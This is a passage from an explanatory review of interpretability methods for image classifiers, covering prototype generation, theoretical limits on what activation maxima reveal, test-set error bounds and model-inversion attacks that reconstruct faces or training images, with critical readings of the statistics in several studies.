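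It is much less clear that the network processes a prototype as it would a photograph. Tagade and Rumbelow compared each image with an average, whereas Geirhos and colleagues compared images in pairs, and a composite picture can match an average more easily than it can match a single image. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part common to the class and a part specific to that photograph, and that the two parts are unrelated and vary equally across units. Any two photographs then correlate at 0.5, because they share half their variance. A photograph correlates at about 0.71 (1/√2) with the average of many, because averaging removes most of what is specific to each photograph. An image that produced only the common part would correlate at almost 1 with the average.

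Such an image would score higher on similarity than any photograph because it lacks the peculiarities of individual photographs. This would hold even if the photographs were compared one at a time, since the image would correlate at 0.71 with each of them, while they would correlate at only 0.5 with one another. Maximizing a logit is a good way to get a similar image because it combines the typical features of a class without depicting any particular scene. A similarity higher than that of photographs is therefore evidence that the prototype contains much of what the class has in common, as the network represents it. This is a weaker finding than that the network processes the prototype naturally.

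*Feature Accentuation* (2024) found the same pattern with a different method and a pairwise comparison. Its method starts the search from a real photograph instead of noise, and raises the chosen logit while penalizing changes to the activations in an early layer. The resulting images, which the paper calls "supernatural", correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another. Without the penalty, the images drifted towards the unnatural activations of ordinary feature visualizations, even though they had started as photographs.

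Starting from a photograph is useful when an examiner already has an image that the model got wrong. For example, one classifier had labelled a barber's shop as a truck. When *Feature Accentuation* altered the photograph to raise the "truck" logit, the result suggested that the network had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. But the method can also add features that the network did not detect in the original photograph. Raising the "school bus" logit on a photograph of an iguana produced parts of a bus, although the iguana was strong evidence against that class. The paper therefore adds a mask that hides changes in regions that did not contribute to the original score.

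A picture can produce natural activations and still be hard to recognize. Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses the statistics of a network's activations. In a late layer of ResNet50, DeepInversion's pictures were closer to real photographs, at a distance of 35.8 compared with 58.8 for VITAL's. But CLIP recognized the class in only 29.9% of DeepInversion's pictures, less than half its rate for VITAL's.

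Path similarity can even hinder the search for failures. On Geirhos and colleagues' scale, photographs of waterbirds score 1 on average by definition, but looking at one does not reveal whether the network relies on the bird or the water. A photograph of an empty lake that the network labels "waterbird" would be far more informative. It would probably have a lower path similarity to the class, because the units that respond to beaks and feathers would be inactive, and an examiner who kept only the images with the highest similarity might discard it. *Feature Accentuation* acknowledges this problem, noting that pictures may have to depart from the original image to reveal spurious features, although its own penalty discourages such departures.

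### Gowns and mortarboards

Tagade and Rumbelow also tried to use prototypes to predict errors. They generated prototypes from ResNet-18 for two ImageNet classes that often appear together, "academic gown" and "mortarboard" (the flat square cap worn at graduations). The gown prototype prominently showed a face with light skin. The face in the mortarboard prototype was much fainter. They formed a hypothesis from each observation and tested it on new photographs.

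The first was that the network would recognize gowns more reliably on lighter-skinned people. The researchers collected photographs of people in academic gowns from the internet, 50 of lighter-skinned people and 50 of darker-skinned people, and tried to match the two sets for image quality, setting and size. ResNet-18 labelled 72.5% of the first set correctly and 60% of the second. It gave "academic gown" an average probability of 0.62 for the first set and 0.54 for the second.

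A difference of 12.5 percentage points could easily arise by chance in samples this small. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

With p₁ = 0.725, p₂ = 0.6 and 50 photographs in each set, the standard error of the difference is 0.094, or about 9 percentage points. The observed difference of 12.5 points is only 1.3 times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points in favour of darker-skinned people to 31 points in favour of lighter-skinned people. If the true difference were 12.5 points, a study would need about 220 photographs in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

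The numbers are also inconsistent, because 72.5% of 50 photographs is 36.25, not a whole number. Both percentages would fit sets of 40, with 29 and 24 correct, which would raise the standard error slightly, to about 10 points. The hypothesis may still be right. Tagade and Rumbelow looked through the ImageNet training images and report that lighter-skinned people are over-represented. However, an outside auditor could not have done that, and an imbalance in the data does not prove that the network's accuracy depends on skin colour. A better test would change only the skin colour in each photograph, so that differences between the gowns or settings could not affect the result.

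The second hypothesis was that the network would mistake a mortarboard for a gown if the picture also contained a face. To test it, the researchers compared photographs of mortarboards with and without faces, making sure that those with faces contained no gowns.

| Photographs of mortarboards | Correct | Mean probability of "mortarboard" | Mean probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
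| With a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

This evidence is considerably better. If these sets also held about 50 photographs each, the standard error would be between 7 and 8 points, and the 21.8-point drop is nearly three times that. The probabilities also point to the specific confusion that the hypothesis predicted. The probability of "academic gown" rose by 0.20, while the combined probability of all the other classes except "mortarboard" fell from 0.18 to 0.08. If faces had only made the photographs harder to classify, perhaps because the cap took up less of the frame, the lost probability should have spread over many classes.

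Even so, the photographs with faces probably also contained shoulders and clothing, which a photograph of a cap on a table would lack and which might have led the network to predict a gown. Covering the faces in the same photographs would show whether they were responsible. The network misclassified at most 29.5% of the mortarboards with faces as gowns, so the face seems to be one influence among several. This rate is well below Adebayo and colleagues' threshold for calling a model reliant on a feature.

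The mortarboard result is still a good example of what these methods are for. Someone looked at two synthesized pictures, predicted an error that a test set's average accuracy would not reveal, and found it in new photographs. But two hypotheses about a pair of related classes are not enough to estimate how often prototypes lead to real flaws, or how many flaws they miss. The study also had no comparison group, so someone who had never seen the prototypes might have guessed that a network would associate graduation clothes with faces, or noticed it after looking at a dozen internet photographs.

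A prototype may also show a class's dominant features better than its rarer weaknesses. Tagade and Rumbelow later entered a competition to find trojans, which are flaws planted in a model on purpose. For that entry they replaced logit maximization with an objective based on cosine similarity, because they had found that maximizing the logit "tended to obscure subtler features", as Casper, Yun and colleagues report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024).

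### ProDG: letting a generator draw the prototypes

ProDG's prototypes look like photographs because the text-to-image model FLUX.1-schnell draws them. ProDG targets individual channels in the last layer before the classifier's final weighted sum, rather than whole classes. It keeps the weights of both the classifier and the generator fixed and learns a prompt for each channel. The prompt is a list of numbers that replaces encoded words, and the program adjusts it by gradient descent until the generator draws what the channel responds to. Borycki and colleagues describe the prototypes less exactly, as coming directly from the classifier's weights.

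The program optimizes for purity, which is measured at the point in the image where the channel is most active. Purity is the channel's activation divided by the length of the vector of all the channels' activations at that point. If a layer had two channels with activations of 3 and 4, the vector's length would be √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the second channel's purity would be 4/5 = 0.8. A purity of 1 would mean that no other channel was active there.

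Single channels often respond to a mixture of things, so ProDG also rotates the axes along which it measures activations. In the example, an axis pointing in the direction (0.6, 0.8) turns the activations (3, 4) into (5, 0), with a purity of 1. Rotating the final layer's weights in the same way leaves the logits unchanged. If both original weights are 1, the logit is 3 + 4 = 7. After the rotation, the weights are 1.4 and −0.2, and the logit is still 1.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 0 = 7.

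The search has these steps:

1. Have the generator draw pictures from the names of the classes, and give each channel the name whose pictures have the highest purity for it.
2. Hold the prompts fixed and adjust the rotation to raise the average purity.
3. Hold the rotation fixed and adjust the prompts to raise purity, with one penalty for moving far from the original class name and another for drawing two pictures that cause similar activations.
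4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 for 15,000 iterations, the first 1,500 of which adjust only the rotation.

To explain a prediction, the program takes each channel's average activation in the photograph, sets it to zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by the channel's weight for the predicted class. It then displays generated pictures for the channels with the largest results. After the rotation, a channel can have a negative average activation and a negative weight. Their product raises the logit, but the explanation never shows that channel because its activation was set to zero. Explanations can therefore be incomplete even though the rotation is guaranteed to preserve every prediction.

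Other parts of the design could also hide failures. Purity does not depend on activation strength, so activations of 0.3 and 0.4 give the same purity as 3 and 4, and a high-purity picture may not raise any logit much. The search also starts from class names, with a penalty for moving away from them. That should work well for channels that respond to ears or shells, but a hospital's metal token is not a class name, and a prompt that starts as "pneumonia" might never reach it.

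Borycki and colleagues show that accuracy is the same with or without ProDG (80.8% for a ResNet50 on ImageNet), which the mathematics already guarantees. They also show that the pictures for a given channel differ, which is useful to know because the search could have produced the same image every time. They did not run Geirhos and colleagues' check. Pictures from a good generator would probably do well on it, though a realistic picture of a tortoise could cause tortoise-like activations whether or not the search had revealed anything about the classifier.

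In a user study, participants saw a photograph and two sets of prototypes. One set came from the class names that activated the classifier most strongly, and the other from randomly chosen names. They chose the set that better matched the photograph. They were right 73% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 50% for guessing, and did worse on a dataset of closely related bird species. But someone could succeed at this task by noticing that one set looks more like the photograph, without learning why the classifier made its prediction or when it would be wrong.

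None of the experiments used a classifier with a known spurious feature or a planted flaw, so they don't show whether ProDG would reveal one. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that specialized subjects would need a specialized generator. Even with an ordinary subject such as waterbirds, water in the prototypes might come from the generator rather than the classifier. Also running ProDG on a classifier trained with balanced backgrounds would help separate the two, because water that appeared only in the first classifier's prototypes would probably reflect what that classifier had learned.

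## What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Prototype generation was a response to evidence that one feature visualization method produced unnatural activations. Geirhos and colleagues also raised a more general problem that better pictures would not solve. They proved that even if a search finds the inputs with the highest and lowest scores, those two inputs guarantee almost nothing about the scores of other inputs, unless the observer already knows a lot about the function.

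### Predicting from two points

The theory treats a unit or a class probability as a function f. Its input x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel values, and its output is also between 0 and 1. An observer knows the inputs where f is lowest and highest, along with the values f_min and f_max at those inputs, and must predict f(x) for every other input. Geirhos and colleagues call any rule for making these predictions a decoder and judge it by its largest error on any input. This setup favors feature visualization because it supplies the true maximum, while a real search may stop at a local peak.

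One decoder ignores the pictures and always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. Every value of f lies between f_min and f_max, so the error is never more than half the range:

|f(x) − (f_min + f_max)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

This is Proposition 1. If activations run from 0.2 to 0.8, a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.3.

Theorem 1 states that no decoder can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. For any decoder and any function, there is another function with the same two extremes on which the decoder errs by at least that much. This holds whether the observer knows nothing about the function or knows that it is a neural network, a trained neural network, piecewise affine (made of straight pieces) or monotonic (never changing direction).

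Theorem 2 covers the easier task of deciding only whether f(x) is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. Here too, for every decoder and every pair of distinct extremes, some function with those extremes makes the decoder wrong on at least one input.

### Two functions and two classifiers

The proof of both theorems uses a pair of functions. In the simplest case, x is a single number, and both functions have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first, f₁, stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second, f₂, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays at 1.

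At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. The observer has the same information in both cases and so has to make the same prediction, g. The error is g for f₁ and 1 − g for f₂. These add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Even a guess about whether the value is nearer the top or the bottom is wrong for one of the two functions.

The flat stretches might seem like a cheat. Because f₂ reaches its maximum everywhere from 0.5 to 1, a repeated search could find a different maximum and give the game away. But tilting the flat stretches slightly leaves each function with a single highest point and a single lowest point, and the functions still differ by 0.9 in the middle:

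| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted f₁ | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 1 |
| Tilted f₂ | 0 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 1 |

The same pair can become two bird classifiers. Let b measure how much the bird looks like a waterbird and w how much of the background is water, both from 0 to 1. Classifier A scores "waterbird" as 0.95b + 0.05w, classifier B scores it as 0.05b + 0.95w, and each predicts "waterbird" when its score is above 0.5.

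| Image | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 |

Both classifiers have the same visualizations, a waterbird on water at the top and a landbird on land at the bottom. But A labels all four groups correctly, while B mislabels every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. If someone turns the landbird on land into the waterbird on water by adding water and then swapping the bird, the scores from A and B follow the tilted f₁ and f₂ exactly. An examiner who noticed the water in the top picture and suspected a shortcut would be right about B but wrong about A.

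In the earlier toy example of feature visualization, the picture showed how much the classifier relied on water because the input had a fixed length, so more water meant less bird. Here both can reach their maximum at once. A penalty restores the tradeoff. Maximizing the score minus 0.5(b² + w²) gives b = 0.95 and w = 0.05 for A, and the reverse for B. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularization can make affine functions (weighted sums plus a constant) predictable in this way, but deep networks are not affine. When a score depended on either a beak or water, whichever was stronger, the limit on length kept the water out of the picture.

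Showing the observer more pictures does not solve the problem in general because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently, even close to those peaks. The same argument applies to the real photographs that activate a unit most.

### How much the observer would have to know

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis for narrower and narrower classes of function. The middle column below gives the error an observer cannot rule out, as a share of the range.

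| What the observer knows about the function | Error in the predicted value | Can the observer tell which extreme is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half | No |
| It is a neural network | Half | No |
| It is a trained neural network | Half | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | Half, unless L is small | Only if L is small |
| It is piecewise affine | Half | No |
| It is monotonic | Half | No |
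| It is convex (never above a straight line between two of its points) | At least a quarter | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | Half in some cases | Not in general |
| It is affine, with one input | None | Yes |
| It is constant | None | Yes |

Prediction is exact only in the last two rows. Two points determine a straight line, and a constant function has the same value everywhere. With two inputs, an affine function has three unknown numbers, and the extremes may not determine them all. In their proof, Geirhos and colleagues treat a minimum at (0, 0) as enough to recover such a function exactly, but classifiers A and B are a counterexample, so the problem is slightly wider than they state.

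The limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, caps how fast the output can change as the input changes. It is the most interesting case because it could apply to a real network. The impossibility proof requires L to be at least twice the average slope between the two extremes. In the one-number example the average slope is 1, so L must be at least 2. If the observer knew that L was 1.2, then f(0.25) could be at most 0.3, because the function starts at 0, and at least 0.1, because it must still reach 1. The observer could then tell which extreme f(x) was nearer to for every x outside the interval from about 0.42 to 0.58.

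Ordinary image classifiers are unlikely to meet this condition. If an adversarial example moves a probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1 by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, then L is about 100.

### Worst cases and typical networks

Theorem 1 concerns the worst case, so it does not show that visualizations are uninformative about the networks people actually train. In the theorem, a "trained" network is one that minimizes the expected error for some distribution of data, and the proof constructs a distribution to suit each function. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training on photographs produces networks like these, but they point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn.

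Experiments with people suggest that synthesized images carry some information about how a channel responds to other inputs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants synthesized images for a channel in GoogLeNet and asked which of two photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 92% of the time when the reference images were real photographs instead.

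This was an easy version of the question in Theorem 2, because one photograph in each pair produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) used a harder task, in which accuracy with synthesized images was 67%, only slightly better than with no reference images. Participants may also give some correct answers without understanding the unit. In an example from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), the photographs that activate a unit least make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn, so a participant can choose the photograph without corn and have no idea what the unit does detect.

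Geirhos and colleagues see no conflict between these results and their theorems. A person's way of reading the pictures may happen to work for the units in an experiment, but the person can't know beforehand whether it will work for the next one. The researchers compared 84 units in GoogLeNet to look for a possible warning sign. People interpreted a unit better when the gradient changed direction less over the first steps of the search (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score). A second measure, which covered the whole search, had no significant correlation with interpretability, so the angle is not yet a usable test of which pictures to trust.

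### Why a random test set is different

Tagade and Rumbelow replied that the same objection applies to every existing way of evaluating a model. Two models can behave identically on a test set and still differ on some future input. They concluded that feature visualization should complement test-set measurements, and that nobody should expect it to answer every question about a model.

They are right if the aim is to predict the output for every possible input. A million test images establish the model's output for those images and, without further assumptions, leave it open everywhere else. But a random test set can answer another question, which is how often the model errs. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets out the guarantee. Suppose that a classifier's true error rate is ε. The probability that it labels m independently drawn images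 correctly is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε ≤ ln(1/δ)/m

with confidence 1 − δ. A classifier that makes no errors on 1,000 random images therefore has an error rate of at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If it makes k errors, a simple version of the bound is

ε ≤ k/m + √[ln(1/δ)/(2m)]

For 27 errors in 1,000 images this gives 6.6%, and an exact calculation gives about 3.7%.

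The bound holds for any classifier, however complicated, if nobody used the test images to choose it and the images are independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about. A maximum supports no such bound, because the search chose the input for its extreme score rather than at random. If the four groups of bird images were equally common, classifier B would have only about a 0.1% chance of labelling all ten of ten random images correctly. But a perfect search for the maximum would return the same picture for A and B, no matter how many times an examiner ran it.

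Random images can also support guarantees about what a single unit represents. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) consider methods that compare a unit's activations with a list of concepts and choose the best match. For 1,000 concepts and 10,000 random images, their formula gives 95% confidence that every concept's measured accuracy is within 2.3 percentage points of its true value. But accuracy can be misleading when a concept is rare. In one of their simulated cases, a concept appears in 0.1% of images and the unit is active for 5%. The unit's activity matches the concept's presence or absence in 95% of images, but fewer than 2% of the images that activate the unit contain the concept.

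A test-set bound is similarly weak for rare groups. If waterbirds on land were as rare as they are in the Waterbirds dataset, a bound on classifier B's overall error would be correct but wouldn't show that B got every waterbird on land wrong. An examiner who suspected this could collect 60 random photographs of waterbirds on land. If a classifier got them all right, its error rate on that group would be at most 5%, with 95% confidence. This test doesn't require the training data, but someone has to think of the group first, and a synthesized picture can help with that.

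### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

To show that a model has a flaw, an examiner needs only one kind of input on which it fails, and the theorems do not make this any harder. Tagade and Rumbelow used synthesized pictures to predict that faces would cause errors on mortarboards, but their evidence came from new photographs. A misleading picture would have wasted some of their time, but the photographs would still have been reliable evidence.

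Showing that a model has no flaws requires a claim about every kind of input. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) notes that an auditor of an online platform has to observe misconduct to prove it, but would have to test every possible input to prove its absence. The paper also studies a platform that can change its model after the audit, as long as the changed model still gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. If the model can fit any data, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling for estimating how differently the model treats two groups. This result is about estimating an average, so a targeted search may still be the better way to find a single failure.

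The top picture for each of A and B shows a sensible waterbird, but only A is reliable. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore go too far when they suggest that examiners can use prototypes to check that a model's features are sensible and conclude that it will work reliably in practice. Elsewhere they acknowledge that they have no formal proof that such pictures will be consistently useful.

Pictures that show no flaw can still be weak evidence that a model is sound, if the examiner knows how often the method misses flaws. Suppose that 30% of similar models have a certain flaw, and that the method reveals it in half of those models and never raises a false alarm. If the pictures show no flaw, the probability that the model has it falls from 30% to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. If the method revealed 90% of such flaws, the probability would fall to about 4%. Researchers have to measure this detection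 rate on models with known flaws, because it cannot be derived from the mathematics of maximization. The rate for one kind of flaw may not hold for another.

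## Model inversion: recovering traces of the training data

Model inversion tries to reconstruct training data from a trained model's outputs, activations or weights. If a bird classifier's weights hold some trace of the lakes in its training photographs, inversion might reveal the lakes to an examiner who cannot get the photographs.

The technique began as a privacy attack. An early study used a linear model from personalized medicine to infer sensitive genomic information about patients. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart's *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* extended the attack to other kinds of model, including facial recognition, by exploiting the confidence values that a model returns with its predictions. Someone who knows a person's name can search for a face that the model confidently assigns to that name. Researchers later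 used similar searches to copy models without their training data and to look for bias.

### Three tasks with one name

The term "model inversion" covers three tasks, which differ in what the examiner starts from and in what the search tries to minimize:

| Task | Starting point | Quantity to minimize |
|---|---|---|
| Class inversion | A class y | −log p(y given x) + R(x) |
| Representation inversion | The activations r that an image caused in one layer | ‖r(x) − r‖ / ‖r‖ |
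| Training-data reconstruction | The weights θ | ‖θ − Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ)‖² + penalties |

Class inversion produces a typical member of a class. It is close to activation maximization, with the class probability as the target and R(x) as the prior.

Representation inversion shows how much information about an image a given layer retains. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) is an early example. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct images, and recovered colours and rough contours even from an ImageNet classifier's class probabilities. If an examiner could recover a hospital's metal token from a late layer of a pneumonia detector, the detector would have kept that information, though its predictions might not depend on it.

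Training-data reconstruction looks for the actual images that the model learned from.

### DeepInversion and the statistics left by training

In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepInversion, a form of class inversion that takes its prior from the network itself. They wanted to train a new network to imitate an old one without the original data, but the images from older methods were too unnatural to learn from.

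The solution relies on batch normalization, which many image networks use to keep activations in a steady range. During training, a batch-normalization layer subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. The layer also keeps running averages of the means and variances, which the finished network needs to process new images. Anyone who downloads the weights gets these averages too.

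DeepInversion works as follows:

1. Fill a batch of images with random noise and assign a class to each.
2. Run the batch through the network, and record the class probabilities and the mean and variance of every channel.
3. Compute the class loss, which is −log of the probability of each image's assigned class.
4. Add penalties for large pixel values and for differences between neighbouring pixels.
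5. Add a penalty for differences between the batch's channel statistics and the stored ones.
6. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to the pixels, take a small step that reduces it, and return to step 2.

The penalty in step 5 is

R = Σₗ ‖μₗ − mₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σₗ² − vₗ‖

where l numbers the layers, μₗ and σₗ² list the channel means and variances for the synthesized batch, and mₗ and vₗ list the stored ones. The bars mean the length of the difference, which for a single channel is its absolute value.

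Suppose a layer has one channel, which responds to beaks, with a stored mean of 0.4 and a stored variance of 0.25. Early in the search, the channel's activations at four positions are 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 (a real batch would have many thousands). Their mean is 1.2 and their variance is 0.05, so the penalty is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. Later the activations are 0, 0, 0.4 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24, so the penalty is 0.01. The early activations would fit a picture covered in beaks, and the later ones would fit a picture with one beak and little else nearby.

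The matching term makes a large difference. Yin and colleagues inverted a network with 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and trained a new network on the resulting images. With the class loss alone, the new network reached 13.6% accuracy on real images, barely better than guessing. Adding the pixel penalties raised this to 30.0%, and then adding the matching term raised it to 91.4%.

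DeepInversion needs no training images, but it uses the network's stored batch normalization statistics, which summarize all of them. Networks without batch normalization, including most vision transformers, don't store these statistics, so an examiner has to find another prior. VITAL, for example, compares activations with those of real photographs.

### Why robust networks give clearer pictures

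In an ordinary network, representation inversion can closely match the target image's activations without producing an image that looks like the target. For example, a program can adjust a photograph of a dog until its activations closely match those of a waterbird, while the picture still looks like a dog with faint noise on it. This happens because the network is sensitive to tiny pixel changes, the same sensitivity that makes adversarial examples possible.

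Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity. For each training image, a program looks for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. In *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, Boychev (2023) trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one with adversarial training and one without. Each alteration could have a total length of up to 0.5, or about 0.009 for each of an image's 3,072 numbers if spread evenly. The ordinary network classified 93.2% of normal images correctly but only 0.36% of altered ones. The adversarially trained network classified 85% of normal images and 64.6% of altered ones correctly.

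Faint patterns barely affect a robust network, so the search has to make large, visible changes to reach its target. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found that such networks could be inverted well even for images unlike their training data. It suggests that two images may have to look alike for these networks to represent them similarly.

An auditor will usually have to examine an ordinary network. A noisy inversion of such a network is not evidence that it failed to learn what a bird looks like, and when an inversion is clear, much of the clarity may come from the prior. Retraining the network to be robust would not solve the problem, because it would require the training data and the new network might rely on different features. It also reduced accuracy by eight points in Boychev's experiment.

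### Inversion through a generator

The prior can also come from an image generator G, which turns a short list of numbers w into a picture. The search adjusts w instead of the pixels:

w* = argmin [ −log p(y given G(w)) + λL(w) ]

Here L(w) is a penalty that steers the search towards realistic pictures.

Attacks of this kind reportedly recovered recognizable faces more than 90% of the time. Researchers usually measured success with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs, and counted a reconstruction as correct if that classifier identified the right person. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) rechecked 27 set-ups, mostly attacks on face classifiers. They showed each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, alongside four real photographs of the person, and asked whether it matched them. When they tested Gemini with real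 photographs instead of reconstructions, it accepted 93.8% of the true matches and 4.4% of the false ones. By this measure, no attack reached a success rate of 80%, and one attack's rate fell from 91.4% to 28.4%.

The second classifier was responding to something people cannot see. In one test, it accepted 89.0% of reconstructions that did not look like the person, but only 0.9% of unrelated photographs that the researchers had randomly labelled with names. Networks that learn the same task from the same data evidently make some of the same mistakes, so agreement from a similar classifier does not confirm that a reconstruction resembles its target. This may also explain why other ImageNet classifiers recognized between 80% and 94% of DeepInversion's pictures, while CLIP, which learned from captions, recognized only 29.9% in Görgün and colleagues' test.

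Ho and colleagues also compared two generators, with the same classifier and the same attack:

| Generator's training images | Accepted by second classifier | Accepted by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, photographs of faces | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| MetFaces, faces in works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |

No one in the private dataset appeared in FFHQ, so when a reconstruction resembled the right person, the likeness must have come from the classifier. The classifier held the same information when it was paired with the generator trained on art, but almost none of it appeared in those reconstructions. A feature may therefore be missing from a reconstruction only because the generator can't produce it.

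A feature's presence in a synthesized image is also ambiguous, since the generator may have added it. One check is to compare how often the feature appears with and without the classifier's guidance. If water appears in 60 of 100 gull pictures made without guidance and 65 of 100 made with it, the water probably comes from the generator. If it appears in 95 of the guided pictures instead, that would suggest it comes from the classifier, especially if the same happens with a generator trained on different photographs.

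### Reconstructing individual images

Class inversion rarely reproduces an actual training image. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered dozens of them from the weights of a small classifier. Their method uses a theorem about certain simple networks with two classes. If such a network classifies every training image correctly and training continues long enough, its weights approach, apart from their overall scale, a weighted sum of gradients:

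θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of image xᵢ, and ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output for that image with respect to the weights. The number λᵢ is zero except for the images closest to the boundary between the classes. The examiner knows θ and searches for images and values of λ that make the two sides equal.

A linear classifier with two-pixel images shows how this works, because its gradient is simply the image. Suppose the training set is (1, 0) in one class and (0, 1) in the other. The theorem gives weights of (1, −1), which is 1·(1, 0) − 1·(0, 1). However, the images (6, 5) and (5, 6) give the same weights and the same scores of 1 and −1, as does any pair made by adding the same number to all four pixels of the training images. If the examiner knows that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, only the true pair fits both the weights and the scores.

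Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that the problem is general. Without prior knowledge, and if the training images do not vary in every possible direction, infinitely many false training sets satisfy the equation for a two-layer network, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. They also trained on CIFAR-10 images after adding to every pixel a constant that the simulated attacker did not know. The attack recovered only vague likenesses when the constant was 0.5 and failed when it was 5. They conclude that longer training makes reconstruction less reliable, whereas Haim and colleagues had found that it improved the pictures. The results are compatible because Haim and colleagues used the known range of pixel values.

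The method is also hard to scale to large training sets. Haim and colleagues' main network had about 4.07 million weights and was trained on 500 images of 3,072 pixel values each. Each weight gives one equation, so there were about 4.07 million equations for about 1.54 million unknowns. By the same count, a ResNet50's roughly 25.6 million weights could determine only about 170 ImageNet-sized images, but it was trained on more than a million. Priors reduce the number of unknowns, and *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes. But *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that such attacks still work only with up to a few thousand training images and mostly with simple, fully connected networks. *ImpMIA* itself uses the equation for an easier task, identifying which images in a pool of candidates the model was trained on.

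### Looking for bias with inversion

Few studies have used inversion to diagnose bias. Mehmanchi, Nouri and Sabokrou (2023) did so in *Revealing Model Biases*, using Haim and colleagues' method. They added a small square to every training image, with a different shade for each class, so that a network could tell the classes apart by the square alone. The square was always in the top left corner in one version, and in one of several places in harder versions. They expected a network that relied on the square to yield poor reconstructions of the objects. They tested this by measuring how similar the ten best reconstructions were to the matching training images, on a scale where 1 means identical.

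For networks trained on 100 pictures of food and animals, the results were as follows:

| Training images | Test accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No square | 69.2% | 0.680 |
| Square in one corner | 65.0% | 0.635 |
| Square in one of five places per class | 68.2% | 0.698 |

The network with the easiest shortcut had the worst reconstructions, but the differences are small and the study reports only one network for each row. The similarity score is also hard to interpret without a network to compare against. With no planted square, a handwritten-digit classifier had 89.8% accuracy and a similarity of 0.19, while a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had 77.1% accuracy and a similarity of 0.52. Computing the score requires training images, so someone without them would have to judge the reconstructions by eye.

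Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, examined a much larger model, whose training data OpenAI has not released. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. The researchers started from noise and adjusted an image until its embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as that of a written prompt. The model was a vision transformer without batch normalization, so they relied on random rotations, colour changes and noise, along with penalties on the pixels. They made 100 images for each prompt and had another CLIP model classify each as showing a man or a woman:

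| Subject of the prompt | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Successful university student | 98 | 2 |
| Person with a high-paying job | 96 | 4 |
| Person with a low-paying job | 97 | 3 |
| Firefighter | 99 | 1 |
| Nurse | 0 | 100 |
| Kindergarten teacher | 0 | 100 |

The figures for nurses and teachers are good evidence of a stereotype. The others are harder to interpret because high-paying and low-paying jobs gave almost the same result, so the model may simply produce men when nothing in the prompt suggests women. A prompt such as "a person" would have provided a baseline, but the study did not include one. The counts also exaggerate the model's preferences, because each search looks for the best match. If a male nurse matched the prompt only slightly less well than a female one, most searches could still end with a woman. The model that classified the images may also share the stereotype, though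 it agreed with the prompt more than 99% of the time when the prompt specified a gender.

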